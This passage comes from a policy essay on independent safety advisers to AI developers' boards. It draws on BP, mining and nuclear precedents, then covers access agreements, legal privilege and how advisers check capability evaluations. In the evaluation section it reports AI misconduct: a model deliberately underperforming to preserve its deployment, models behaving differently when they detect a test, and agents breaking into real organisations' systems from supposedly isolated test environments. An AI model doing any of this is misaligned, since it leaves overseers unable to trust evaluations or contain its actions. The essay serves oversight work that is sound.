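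No adviser can examine everything, so the second sentence is probably the more useful one. In 2009, such a list would have included offshore drilling, unless another independent party was examining it.

### Whether BP's experts made it safer

In its annual report for 2014, BP recorded that Wilson and Sandlin had each visited company sites and reported twice to the safety committee. Sandlin's job was to check whether BP had carried out the 26 recommendations of its own inquiry into the disaster, the *Deepwater Horizon Accident Investigation Report*. BP had completed 25 of them by the end of 2014. Sandlin agreed to stay until summer 2016, while Wilson was due to finish in April 2015, almost eight years after his appointment.

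A count like 25 out of 26 is easy for directors to follow, and hard for management to exaggerate if an outsider checks each item. But BP had written the list, so Sandlin could have found every item complete without anyone asking whether the list was long enough.

Wilson also advised the managers whose work he monitored. This probably got him better information than he would have had as an inspector, but someone who has helped to shape a safety programme has a reason to think well of it. The chief executive attended every meeting of the safety committee in 2014. Its members talked afterwards without executives, and they met privately with the general auditor and the head of ethics and compliance. BP mentions no private meetings with Wilson or Sandlin, though there may well have been some. A safety committee at an AI developer should schedule such meetings, preferably before management presents.

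The safety record after 2010 is mixed. BP reported that its main safety measures, including process safety events, leaks and injuries, were better in 2015 than in 2014 or five years earlier, although a contractor died that year. The committee credited Wilson with a lasting effect on safety culture in Downstream. But according to *Slack management exposed BP to high safety risk*, a news story about a leaked report that BP had written with two other companies, Downstream trailed rivals such as Shell by up to seven years in managing information to reduce safety risks and financial losses. Poor handling of engineering information had caused or contributed to 15% of the 500 high-risk incidents reviewed for the report.

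It is hard to say how much of the improvement, if any, was due to the experts. In September 2010 BP announced an internal safety function with specialists inside operating units and defined rights to intervene in the units' work, whereas Wilson and Sandlin could only report. From March 2014 the company was also under a five-year agreement with the US Environmental Protection Agency to resolve questions about suspension and debarment, which can shut a company out of government contracts (BP, 2016). The agreement brought in an independent auditor, who worked alongside monitors appointed under BP's plea agreement.

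The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's verdicts on BP seem to conflict. In 2007 it recommended that BP appoint a non-executive director with expertise in refining and process safety. In April 2016 its Macondo investigators thought that BP's board could have been more effective, despite hiring Wilson and taking other steps. A month later, according to the agency's *Recommendations Status Change Summary*, it accepted what BP had done as an alternative to following the recommendation exactly.

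The investigators were mostly concerned with the 2010 board, and BP had since added directors with relevant backgrounds. These included Frank Bowman, a retired admiral who had run the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme and served on the Baker Panel. He joined the safety committee in November 2010. The agency's summary also mentions an independent refinery expert who was advising the committee a year after Wilson was due to leave. It is unclear whether BP had replaced Wilson. The agency accepted a combination of expert directors and an outside expert, which supports having both more than it supports having an adviser alone.

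### Review boards for mine-waste dams

Mines store tailings, the ground rock and water left after processing ore, behind dams. In 2019, a dam at Brumadinho in Brazil collapsed after an outside firm had certified it as stable. The Global Tailings Review's *Global Industry Standard on Tailings Management*, which followed the collapse, requires companies to appoint an independent tailings review board for the dams whose failure would do the most harm. This board is a panel of outside engineers without the powers of a board of directors.

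The standard is voluntary, but the International Council on Mining and Metals, an industry body, requires its members to follow it. Those members make up about a third of the world's mining industry and operate 12,000 tailings dams, according to Mining Weekly's *Global Industry Standard on Tailings Management puts communities at the forefront*. They committed to meeting the standard at their most hazardous dams by August 2023.

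The review board reports to an executive who is accountable for the safety of the dam. Directors normally hear its views through that executive, which is the weakness a board adviser is supposed to fix. The timing is better, because the engineers start early in a project and can follow the dam through construction and operation, so they know which of their earlier concerns the company dealt with.

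Gerritsen, Johndrow and colleagues report more than 30 years of experience with such panels, under various names, in *Leveraging Knowledge and Experience of a Well-Formed Independent Tailings Review Board* (2023). This suggests that mining companies find the panels worth paying for. It is weaker evidence that the panels prevent failures, and all five writers work for mining companies or engineering consultancies.

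Measuring the boards' effect on dam failures would be difficult. A simple comparison of dams with and without review boards would mislead, because the standard requires the boards at the most hazardous dams. Companies also adopted the boards along with other precautions. Barrick Gold told Mining Weekly that it had six levels of inspection, including instruments in the dams, drone and satellite surveys, internal audits and an independent review committee. If a Barrick dam does not fail, the other precautions may be the main reason.

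Reviewers at Barrick can also check their judgement against years of pressure and movement readings, while an AI adviser has far less data. Engineering News' *Independent tailings management body launched to oversee conformance with global standard* describes plans for an institute, governed by nine people from different interest groups, to oversee whether companies meet the standard. Outsiders have no equivalent body to oversee advisers to AI boards.

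MiningWatch Canada, a campaign group, objects that the standard does not explicitly make safety the guiding principle, and warns that cost-cutting will otherwise keep driving decisions. If the group is right, a review board may correctly find that a dam meets the company's chosen design even though the dam still endangers people downstream.

### Safety review boards at nuclear plants

Nuclear operators have a similar body. Holtec, which owns the Palisades plant in Michigan, describes its Nuclear Safety Review Board as a group of senior experts and executives from inside and outside the company who carry out periodic reviews and audits. They examine equipment failures, safety culture and proposed changes to the plant's design or licence. They also assess how well the plant's staff correct problems they have already found. Such boards usually advise the executives in charge of nuclear operations.

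The practice most worth copying is checking whether old problems have been fixed. An adviser brought in for one model release can find that a test was weak, but will not be there six months later to see whether staff improved it. Teams that mix insiders and outsiders are harder to copy. They combine knowledge of the plant under review with knowledge of other plants, but an adviser team that included the developer's own staff would no longer be independent. The advisers can still ask those staff to explain their work.

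Holtec's description of its board's work does not show whether such boards reduce accidents. Serious nuclear accidents are so rare that one operator's record would provide little evidence either way. A better measure might be how often a board found a problem that the plant's own staff missed. An AI safety committee could keep the same count for its adviser.

Nuclear power also shows a drawback of keeping reviews private. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, US operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to review one another's plants. GAO's *NRC's Relationship With INPO* (1991) found that the institute's reports were not public, unlike the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's notices. About 12 times in two years, the commission had not issued a notice because the institute had already warned the industry, so the public may not have known about those problems.

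Operators may have spoken more openly because they expected privacy, and an AI developer's staff might do the same with a board adviser. The Baker Panel wanted BP's monitor to report publicly, but publishing a refinery's overdue inspections is less risky than publishing instructions for bypassing a model's safeguards. A safety committee could publish the adviser's name, remit and term, and the number of recommendations still open, without revealing the findings.

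### What is different about AI

An adviser at an AI developer would have fewer fixed standards to apply than Wilson had. Federal process safety rules required BP's refineries to investigate incidents, audit their systems and correct faults, so an outsider could check a refinery against written requirements. An AI adviser would often have only the company's own safety framework, and so would have to judge whether its thresholds are set in the right place as well as whether a model's test results cross them.

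AI also changes faster. A refinery runs for decades, so an annual report on its condition will often still be accurate when directors read it. An AI adviser who reported once a year might describe models that customers no longer use. The adviser's skills will also go out of date.

A five-year term, as the Baker Panel proposed, therefore looks too long. But a very short term is also a mistake. Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, pointed out that yearly rotation on OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group left little room for institutional memory, and that its members had no protection against removal. For a board adviser, it seems about right to set a term of two or three years and let only the committee remove the adviser, and only for stated reasons. Specialists on the adviser's team can change more often.

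Perhaps the most important difference is that BP faced pressure from regulators as well as from its experts. After the Texas City explosion, OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, fined BP more than $21 million, then the agency's largest penalty. The Chemical Safety Board kept its recommendation on directors open for nine years. A BP manager who ignored Wilson had reason to worry about what an inspector would find later. No US agency appears to license frontier models as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactors, so an AI adviser has to rely much more on directors to act.

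Caputo goes further, arguing that independent oversight does not work if it exists only at board level. He would also protect the company's internal safety teams from the chief executive and have them report directly to the board. BP's experience fits this reasonably well, since it ended up with both outside experts and a stronger internal safety function. An adviser at an AI developer would find it easier to get honest answers from staff whom the chief executive could not remove.

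### Standing, scheduled or appointed after an incident

It is easiest to persuade a company to accept an adviser after something has gone wrong. BP hired both Wilson and Sandlin after fatal accidents, when refusing would have looked terrible. But an adviser appointed this way comes too late to help prevent the first disaster and, as BP discovered, may be monitoring a different part of the business when the next one happens. This kind of appointment works best for a limited job, such as confirming that OpenAI's monitors now run on every evaluation, and can end once the adviser has checked the repairs and the directors have seen the results.

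A board can instead call in an adviser for particular decisions. This costs less and gives the adviser less time to grow close to management. It would suit Anthropic's directors, who could use an adviser for each Risk Report, especially those that need their approval. The triggers for calling in the adviser should be in writing, or management will in effect decide when the board gets help. They could include a model coming close to a danger threshold, a change in a published risk rating, or an incident that affects anyone outside the company. But the adviser has to relearn the company's tests each time, which is a serious handicap when a launch is two days away.

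A standing adviser is the better choice for OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which may have to consider several releases in a year. In the invented case of Model K, a standing adviser would probably have known before Tuesday that staff normally tested with search tools, and would have asked why the tools had been left out. A sensible start would be one lead adviser who spends a day or two a week with the evaluation staff and has specialists on call. The committee doesn't need a large permanent team.

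Directors also have to make time for the adviser. Transocean, which owned the Deepwater Horizon, had a permanent board committee for health, safety and environment. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that this committee met once in 2010, the year of the disaster, while the audit committee met 17 times. An AI safety committee should schedule at least four meetings a year with its adviser, whether or not a model release is due.

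If a serious incident happens during a standing adviser's term, the committee should appoint somebody else to investigate it. The adviser may have seen warning signs without recognising them, and should not decide whether that was a reasonable mistake.

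## Agreeing access and confidentiality

An adviser with a secure term of office can still have too little access to be useful. The engagement agreement, the contract that defines the adviser's job, has to specify what the adviser may read, whom they may question and who receives their findings. Both the company and the committee should sign it, because a contract between only the committee and the adviser doesn't oblige the company's employees to give the adviser information.

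Committees have no standard contract to copy. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that developers usually negotiate outsiders' access case by case, and that the public rarely sees the terms. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

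### The main clauses

The agreement should start with the questions the directors want answered. For example, they could ask how much Model K could help a beginner make a pathogen, using the tools that customers will have. "Is Model K safe?" is too broad to answer in a week, and "Did Model K pass its automated biology tests?" would get the same misleading answer that management gave. The adviser should also be free to add questions, so that the job covers problems nobody foresaw. OpenAI already treats independent lab testing as open-ended and lets outside teams apply their own methods.

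The adviser also needs the raw results and logs, including a list of every evaluation staff began on the model, even those they abandoned. Without this list, the adviser can't ask about tests they don't know exist. Such a list would have shown that staff ran eleven evaluations on Model K, not nine. For each evaluation, the adviser should be able to see the full transcripts, the scoring rules, the tools available to the model and the exact version tested. A score alone doesn't show whether the model failed because it didn't know the answer or because it refused to give it.

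Developers already share much of this material with outsiders. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI provided the final model, a "railfree" version and access to the model's raw written reasoning. For its reviews of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, METR received five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. Anthropic also promises to share each final, unredacted Risk Report with at least 200 employees. A company that shares a document this widely would struggle to justify withholding it from the directors' own adviser.

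The adviser should choose which staff to interview and see them without a manager or company lawyer in the room. METR interviewed key Anthropic employees for a review in 2025, so staff interviews are not new to developers. The adviser should begin each interview by explaining that they work for the directors and will leave the employee's name out of the report where they can. In a small team, this may not hide the employee's identity. Model K's safety group has only one biologist, so a report that "a biologist in the group" objected would identify that person. The agreement therefore also needs to forbid retaliation.

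The adviser should be able to request new tests and write the questions without showing them to the team that trained the model. Management may reasonably worry about how much computing power and staff time large tests use. A fixed budget for both would help, with the committee approving anything beyond it. If staff can't finish a test before the vote, they should tell the directors in writing when they expect the results.

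Ten working days between the adviser receiving the papers and the board's vote seems reasonable for a planned release, and two for an urgent decision after an incident. The period should start only when the papers are complete, or management could shorten the review by sending some early and the rest late. A late report should not block the vote automatically, but directors who go ahead without it should record why.

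Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit findings state the assumptions behind them and lapse when those assumptions no longer hold. An adviser's report should do the same. If staff give Model K search tools after the adviser has finished, the report no longer applies to the model the directors are about to release.

Finally, the adviser should send the report to every committee member at the same time, without management's edits. To let management correct mistakes, the adviser could first send staff the factual passages, but not the conclusions, and allow a day for comments. Jurkovic and colleagues found such comments useful when they reviewed part of Anthropic's August Risk Report. The comments helped them clarify some wording and improve their methodology, but didn't change any conclusions. If staff and the adviser still disagree about a fact, the directors should see both accounts.

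The agreement could cover most of this in a paragraph:

> The Company shall give the Adviser a list of every evaluation begun on the model, finished or not, and the raw results and logs of any the Adviser selects. The Adviser may interview any employee or contractor in private, and may require new tests within the agreed budget. The Company shall not penalise anyone for speaking to the Adviser. The Adviser shall send each report directly to all members of the Committee. Management may correct errors of fact in a separate note but may not edit the report.

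### What the company may protect

Management will have good reasons to restrict some material. Anyone who stole the model's weights could run it without the company's safeguards, so the weights should stay on the company's machines. The adviser can still run most useful tests without a copy.

Training methods are harder to deal with because they are among the company's most valuable secrets, but an adviser may need to know whether the test questions were in the training data, which would make the scores misleading. The adviser can usually check this by searching the data under supervision, without learning the whole training process.

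Customers' conversations are often the best evidence of how people misuse a model, though contracts and privacy law limit who can read them. Staff can remove names and account details from a sample, but the adviser should decide how to choose the sample. The adviser should read dangerous findings, such as usable instructions a model has produced for growing a pathogen, on the company's premises, but describe them to the directors only in general terms, since directors can vote without the details.

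The company may also ask how well the adviser protects information. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that METR used to run public models, and in May they tried to reach internal data through a part of its systems that METR had accidentally left exposed. METR (2026) believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but treated both incidents as near misses. A two-person consultancy would probably be easier to attack than METR.

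The best precaution is for the adviser to hold as little confidential information as possible. US bank regulators plan to send and store less of the most sensitive information from their supervision of banks, partly by reviewing it on site, according to *Regulators tighten handling of sensitive exam data* (Sanneh, 2026). They also plan to notify banks of a compromise within 72 hours, and the adviser's agreement could use the same deadline.

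### Secrets the adviser may never see

Some information may be off limits even to an adviser whom management trusts. Seeing classified material requires a security clearance, and US export rules can restrict showing controlled technology to a foreign national, even inside the United States.

Recent discoveries in cryptography show how this could affect a board. AI work at OpenAI and Anthropic uncovered weaknesses in the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret, and the companies reported them to the US government. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026), the companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks. The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause this research and limit further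 work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (December 2026). The companies' statement did not announce a pause.

It is unclear whether any director of either company has seen the findings, and a board adviser might well be refused them. But to decide whether to release such a model, directors need to know whether the safeguards would stop a customer from finding similar weaknesses, not how to break a particular cipher. An adviser can test the safeguards using weaknesses that are already public. For anything that depends on the secret findings, the committee would need a specialist to whom the government is willing to give access, even if that person can report only a conclusion.

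The agreement should also prevent the company from withholding material without telling the directors:

> If the Company withholds anything the Adviser has requested, it shall tell the Committee, as far as the law allows, what kind of material it is, who decided to withhold it and why. The Adviser shall state which conclusions might change if the Adviser saw it.

### Forms of access

A company can protect the same material in several ways, and each leaves the adviser unable to check something different.

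| Form of access | What it protects | What the adviser can't check |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised reading room | Documents, since no copies leave the room | Whether the folder is complete, or whether the analysis still works when someone reruns it |
| Company-managed laptop and account | Files and logs, which stay on company systems | Any system that the account doesn't reach |
| Remote use of the model | Weights and internal documents | How staff trained the model, and whether customers will get the same version and safeguards |
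| Tests run by staff while the adviser watches | Weights, code and test equipment | Anything that staff changed before the session began |
| Written answers or summaries | Almost everything | Whatever the writer left out |

For a standing adviser, a company-managed account is usually the best choice, with a reading room for the few documents that the company can't put on it. An adviser with only a reading room can check a safety assessment against the papers in the folder, but would probably have missed the two biology studies if nobody had put them there. Remote use of a model is good for finding dangerous abilities. But it would not have revealed that Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers were off for some contractors, because a tester reaching the model by another route could have found the classifiers working normally.

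Managed accounts also let the company monitor the adviser. Security staff should log who opens sensitive files, but executives could learn from the adviser's search history which problem the adviser is about to raise with the directors. The agreement should therefore let only security staff see these records, and they should tell the committee's chair whenever they do.

Newer technology may help with the most sensitive material. Irregular, an AI security company that published a whitepaper on the subject with Anthropic, describes hardware that runs a model while hiding the weights and the user's data from everyone outside it. An adviser might be able to use this to test a model without revealing the test questions to the company. Brundage and colleagues also suggest using AI to summarise or analyse information that is too sensitive to share directly. However, an adviser who used the company's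 own model for this would be trusting the system under review.

### Working through a lawyer

The committee's lawyers may suggest that their firm hire the adviser so that legal privilege covers the work. Privilege keeps certain communications with lawyers from being disclosed in court, but hiring the adviser this way protects less than directors might expect.

The idea comes largely from *United States v. Kovel* (1961). Louis Kovel, an accountant at a law firm, refused to answer a grand jury's questions about a client whose taxes it was investigating. A judge sentenced him to a year in prison for contempt, but a federal appeals court overturned the judgment and sent the case back. The court compared an accountant who helps a lawyer understand a client's finances to an interpreter who translates what the client says. A conversation with either could be privileged if its purpose was to get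 legal advice from the lawyer. But the court added that "if the advice sought is the accountant's rather than the lawyer's, no privilege exists".

A security expert who helps the committee's lawyer work out whether the company must report an incident is interpreting technical facts for the lawyer. But an expert is giving their own advice when they tell directors whether a model is too dangerous to release, even if a law firm hired them.

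Such an arrangement can offer little protection, as Capital One learned after a 2019 data breach that affected about 100 million people in the United States. The bank already had a contract with the security firm Mandiant. After the breach, the bank's outside lawyers signed a new agreement for much the same work, under which Mandiant would report to them. The report later went to the board, about 50 employees, four regulators and the bank's accountants.

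In 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered Capital One to give the report to customers who were suing it. The bank had relied on the work-product doctrine, a related rule that protects documents prepared because of litigation. The court found the bank had not shown that the report would have looked much different without the lawsuits. A safety committee that commissions a report before every release would face the same difficulty, because it wants the report for its own decisions.

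Even where privilege applies, it protects the communication but not the facts in it, so a plaintiff could still ask an employee what Model K scored. Directors who cite their reliance on the adviser as a defence will normally have to disclose the advice, and giving a privileged report to a regulator usually ends the protection. Delaware courts can also let stockholders who show good cause see privileged documents, as they did for Walmart stockholders in 2014 in a dispute over alleged bribery in Mexico.

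A committee that still wants privilege for a legal question should ask it separately, through its own lawyer, not the company's general counsel, and limit who receives the answer. It should also keep these messages off company email. In 2020 Delaware's Court of Chancery ordered SoftBank to hand over emails about WeWork that people working for it had sent through accounts at Sprint, a different company, because they could not reasonably expect privacy there.

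Legal privilege can encourage candour, because an adviser who expects a plaintiff's lawyer to read the report may write that a test "leaves some questions open" when they mean that it is worthless. But privilege can also hide a clear warning from the people harmed when directors ignored it. For ordinary safety advice, it seems better for the adviser to write plainly and assume that a court may one day read the report. Directors who want blunter advice can ask for it in a meeting, though a court may also be able to ask what was said there.

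### Advisers with several clients

Because few people can do this work, a good adviser may serve more than one developer. METR (2026), which handles secrets from several organisations, sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, from public to "internally siloed", and limits which staff know what. An advisory firm can similarly give each client a separate team. An adviser who works alone will still know one client's secrets while advising another, even after promising not to repeat them, so committees should be more reluctant to share secrets with a lone adviser.

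An adviser can reasonably use general skills and published methods across clients. If the adviser saw search tools raise a model's biology score at one developer, they may ask the next developer whether it tested with search tools, because any competent tester would ask that. They should not reveal how many points the first model gained or how its developer trained it.

An adviser may find a jailbreak at one company that also works on another client's model. Warning the second company would breach the adviser's confidentiality agreement with the first, but keeping quiet would leave the second exposed. The agreement should therefore require the first company to warn the second within a few days. If it doesn't, the adviser should be free to tell a government testing body.

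These limits would matter most to Anthropic's directors when a Risk Report needs their approval because it compares the company's risks with those of its rivals. An adviser who had worked for a rival might know the comparison was wrong but be unable to say so. METR partly solved this problem in its *Frontier Risk Report* by gathering confidential information from several developers and publishing only what they agreed to disclose. Directors at any of those companies could use the public version without learning a rival's secrets.

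Antitrust law doesn't stop an adviser from having several clients, but competitors that share sensitive information through a consultant can violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. In *Todd v. Exxon* (2001), a federal appeals court revived a lawsuit alleging that oil companies had used a consultant to exchange detailed salary information and hold down pay.

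An adviser who separately warns two boards about the same danger should face fairly little legal risk. But an adviser who tells a board when a rival plans to launch, or that the rival would delay if the board's company did too, could become the go-between for an unlawful agreement, even if a delay would make everyone safer. The adviser should therefore never tell one client about another's prices, release dates or willingness to wait, and each board should make its own decision.

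### Private and public advice

Anthropic has given outside assessors more freedom to publish. Jurkovic and colleagues wrote their October 2026 review under older terms that gave Anthropic a veto, although it made no redactions. For the November review of automated research, Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could say whether it had and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material. OpenAI kept tighter control over the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, since its communications and legal team had to approve METR's post. A board adviser, by contrast, would normally give the directors an unredacted report and have no right to publish.

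Anthropic's August Risk Report shows how much can depend on whether someone reads the public or the private version. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic said in the public version that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and said the overall figure could plausibly be higher, though it thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public statement may have been accurate, but a director who read only that version would not have known how close to a factor of two Anthropic thought it was.

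Private advice lets directors see this kind of detail before a vote, without weeks of negotiation over what to publish. But outsiders can't check whether the directors acted properly on what they heard.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, the AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) makes a broader case for openness, arguing that nobody can develop safety standards by relying on opaque judgement. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system would try to undermine human control, and developers don't make standardised claims that an auditor can simply verify. On Cotra's view, an excellent private adviser might help one board make one decision without helping other researchers find out whether the adviser's methods work.

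Evidence should still be published, but directors should not have to wait for publication to see it. Brundage and colleagues propose giving boards the full audit report and outsiders a summarised or redacted one. The adviser's work could be shared similarly, but the public statement should cover the process more than the findings. After each major release, the adviser could say whether they reported before the board voted, whether the company refused them anything, and whether their conclusions depended on what they couldn't see. They could also publish new testing methods once doing so would no longer reveal a client's secrets.

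The adviser should keep the right to make a statement on leaving. When a listed company's auditor resigns, SEC rules require the company to disclose the resignation and certain disagreements, and to ask the auditor for a letter saying whether it agrees with the company's account. No similar rule appears to cover safety advisers, so the agreement has to include one. The agreement should also let the adviser report suspected lawbreaking to the authorities. SEC Rule 21F-17 stops companies from using confidentiality agreements to block reports of securities violations to the SEC, but a dangerous model may not involve a securities violation.

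## Checking a capability evaluation and a safety assessment for directors

Once the adviser has the raw results, the first technical step is to check whether the test measured the right ability. If it did not, there is no point in checking the arithmetic.

### Writing down the claim

Management's papers usually report results, but directors vote on a claim that the results are meant to support. The adviser should write out that claim in one sentence and get management to agree to the wording before looking at any scores.

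Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has good wording for biology. One of its thresholds covers models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use weapons capable of catastrophic damage. Anthropic thinks the developer of such a model should make a strong case that neither using the product nor stealing the weights would make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.

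For the invented Model K, the claim might be that a biology graduate who uses the model and its search tools for three months will get little closer to making a dangerous pathogen than one who uses an ordinary search engine. The adviser can then compare each part of the claim with what was tested. Model K's nine automated evaluations involved no graduates, no search tools and no comparison group, so they support very little of the claim. The two studies of beginners that management left out match the claim much more closely.

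Management may offer a vaguer claim, for example that the risk "remains within acceptable limits". The adviser should not accept this, because no test result could contradict it.

### Checking what the test measured

A test of what a model can do should normally run with the safeguards off, while a test of how it behaves for customers should run with them on. Directors who see only a number may mistake one kind of test for the other. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily its models break into systems outside their assigned task. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that this tendency can fall more than a hundredfold when a model runs with ChatGPT's software and standing instructions. That result is reassuring about customers' use of the model, but somebody who stole the weights could run it without that software or those instructions.

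The adviser should then check elicitation, including which tools the model had, how long it could reason, how many attempts it got and whether staff had trained it not to refuse. Customers or attackers may later give the model more tools, time or attempts, or train it further not to refuse.

Reading failed attempts is the quickest check. The adviser should pick ten or fifteen at random and work out why the model failed each time. A refusal, a timeout, a misread instruction or a tool crash doesn't show that the model lacks the ability. If broken tools caused several of the failures, staff should rerun the test before directors see a score.

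### Grading and thresholds

A grader can count a wrong answer as right, or the reverse. In ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test that OpenAI uses, a model has to exploit a software flaw and retrieve hidden text as proof. The public version also checks that the model used the intended flaw, but OpenAI's internal version did not. A model that got the text some other way could therefore pass and appear more skilled than it was.

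The same test can also make a model look less skilled than it is. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. The test's creators had suspected that some were impossible, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) also notes. A model that solves 630 tasks scores 70% on the whole test, but 90% on the 700 tasks that at least one OpenAI model has solved. Directors who saw only the 70% might think the model was still far from dangerous.

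The adviser should check thresholds with the same care. Model K's best score was 78, against a threshold of 80. If that test had 100 questions, the margin of error would be about eight points either way, so the result could not show that the model was below the threshold. The adviser should also ask when staff chose 80, and what a model that scores 80 can do that one scoring 70 can't. If nobody knows, the adviser should tell the directors that the threshold is a guess.

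### Whether the model recognised the test

Models increasingly detect when they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. A model that detects a test may behave better than it would in real use. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes an experiment in which researchers edited a model's transcripts. When they removed the model's reasoning that it was in a test, it acted covertly more often. When they inserted such reasoning into other transcripts, it did so less often. The effect was clear but incomplete, and the researchers could not fully explain why.

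A model can also hide an ability, in which case a low score would be a warning sign. The research overview *where we are on evaluation awareness* says that Meta's Muse Spark named the evaluators Apollo and METR in its reasoning and deliberately underperformed to preserve its deployment.

The adviser should ask how often the model mentioned that it might be in a test, and whether it behaved differently when it did. This comparison is imperfect because the model may be most likely to suspect a test in the most dangerous scenarios. It also misses cases where the model suspected a test but didn't write that down. A better check is to rebuild the test from real work, with ordinary files and dull instructions, and run it again. Some developers can also suppress the internal signals associated with suspicion and see how the model's behavior changes.

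### Whether the safeguards were running

For each safeguard that management relies on, the adviser should ask for records from the live system. For a filter, useful records include the share of traffic that passed through it each day since the last safety assessment and a list of every exemption. Such records could have revealed the gap in Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers.

Advisers also need to check that a test environment is isolated as intended. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published in July 2026, describes three cases in which Claude reached the internet during a test and gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the environment connected. An adviser who read only the instructions would have thought the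 test was isolated. Checking the network settings, or trying to reach an outside website from inside the test, would have revealed the connection.

### A worked example: 60 failures

Suppose that staff test whether a model can take over a company's network without human help. The model fails all 60 independent trials on practice networks, and management tells the board that the model does not have this capability.

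If the model succeeds with probability p on each trial, the chance that it fails 60 times in a row is (1 − p)^60. A model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 55% chance of failing all 60 trials, so the test would miss its capability more often than not. For a model that succeeds 10% of the time, the chance is only about 0.2%, so 60 straight failures are good evidence against a success rate that high.

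Statisticians usually draw the line at the rate where the observed result would happen only 5% of the time. Here that means solving (1 − p)^60 = 0.05, which gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049, or about 4.9%.

The 4.9% figure is the 95% upper bound, roughly the highest rate that is still plausible after 60 failures, not a best guess. The true rate may well be zero.

But an attacker can try repeatedly. At a success rate of 4.9%, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is 1 − (1 − 0.049)^100, or about 99%. The evidence that management summarised as "no capability" is therefore compatible with a model that would almost certainly help an attacker break in within 100 attempts.

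More trials help, but slowly:

| Trials, all failures | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | 99% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 10% |
| 6,000 | 0.05% | 5% |

Few developers will run 6,000 trials of a task that takes hours, so counting failures is rarely a practical way to show that a model is safe against an attacker who can keep trying. It is usually better to find out why the model fails, or to show that safeguards would stop the attacker after a few attempts. At the 4.9% rate, a limit of five attempts lowers the chance of succeeding at least once to about 22%. The limit has to hold even if the attacker opens new accounts.

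These numbers hold only if the trials are independent and have the same chance of success. If staff ran six trials on each of ten practice networks, and a model that failed once on a network nearly always failed there again, the evidence would be closer to ten independent trials than to 60. The upper bound would then be about 26%. The grader must also catch every success. If it misses one in five, the bound rises from 4.9% to about 6.1%. Staff must report every trial, including abandoned ones. The bound applies only to the test conditions, not to the same model with better tools or more time.

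The 99% figure is too high if all 100 attempts tend to fail for the same reason, and may be too low if the attacker learns from each failure. The attacker also has to recognise a success. That is easy when breaking into a network, but someone with 100 sets of instructions for growing a pathogen might need months of laboratory work to find out which one was right.

The directors need very little of this. The adviser might send them the following:

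> The tests don't fully support management's claim that the model can't take over a company network without human help. The model failed all 60 attempts, which would be unlikely if it succeeded more than about 5% of the time. It may never succeed, but the tests can't rule out a success rate high enough that an attacker who tried 100 times would almost certainly get in at least once. I read 15 of the failed attempts. In two, a tool crashed. In the other 13, the model followed a wrong idea until its time ran out, and customers will be able to give it four times as long as our testers did. I saw no sign that it suspected it was being tested, though it may not have said so. I recommend waiting two days while staff repeat the test with the longer time limit and show how soon our safeguards would block somebody who kept trying. If the model still fails every time and the safeguards block such a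 person within a few attempts, I would be comfortable with a release. If the model succeeds even once, I would want to talk to you before you vote.

### From test results to a safety assessment

A safety assessment combines many pieces of evidence, and independence matters here as well. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic claims that its models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. It gives four arguments, based on its earlier models, its experiments with deliberately adversarial training, how it trained the current models, and its tests of their behaviour. Anthropic says each argument alone supports only a weaker claim, that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

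Several moderate arguments can add up to a strong one. If each of four arguments had a one-in-five chance of being wrong, for unrelated reasons, the chance that all four were wrong would be about 1 in 600. If a single mistake could invalidate all of them, that chance could be as high as one in five. The adviser should look for the mistake that would undermine the most claims. Evaluation awareness is an obvious candidate, because if models behave well only in tests, staff could be wrong about earlier models as well as the current one.

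Assessments also rely on searches that found nothing, and those results depend heavily on where staff looked. For example, Anthropic's first search for cybersecurity incidents covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set in which Claude also had internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff noticed the missing set in August while assembling transcripts for METR, and found a fourth incident in it, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automatic filter picked out 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The wider search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

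Finding all four is encouraging, but by the same arithmetic as in the worked example, a search that catches only about half of all incidents would have a 5% chance of finding all four, even if they were independent. The four were also alike, since they all happened in tests built by the same outside partner. The adviser could hide twenty varied examples among the transcripts and see how many the search finds.

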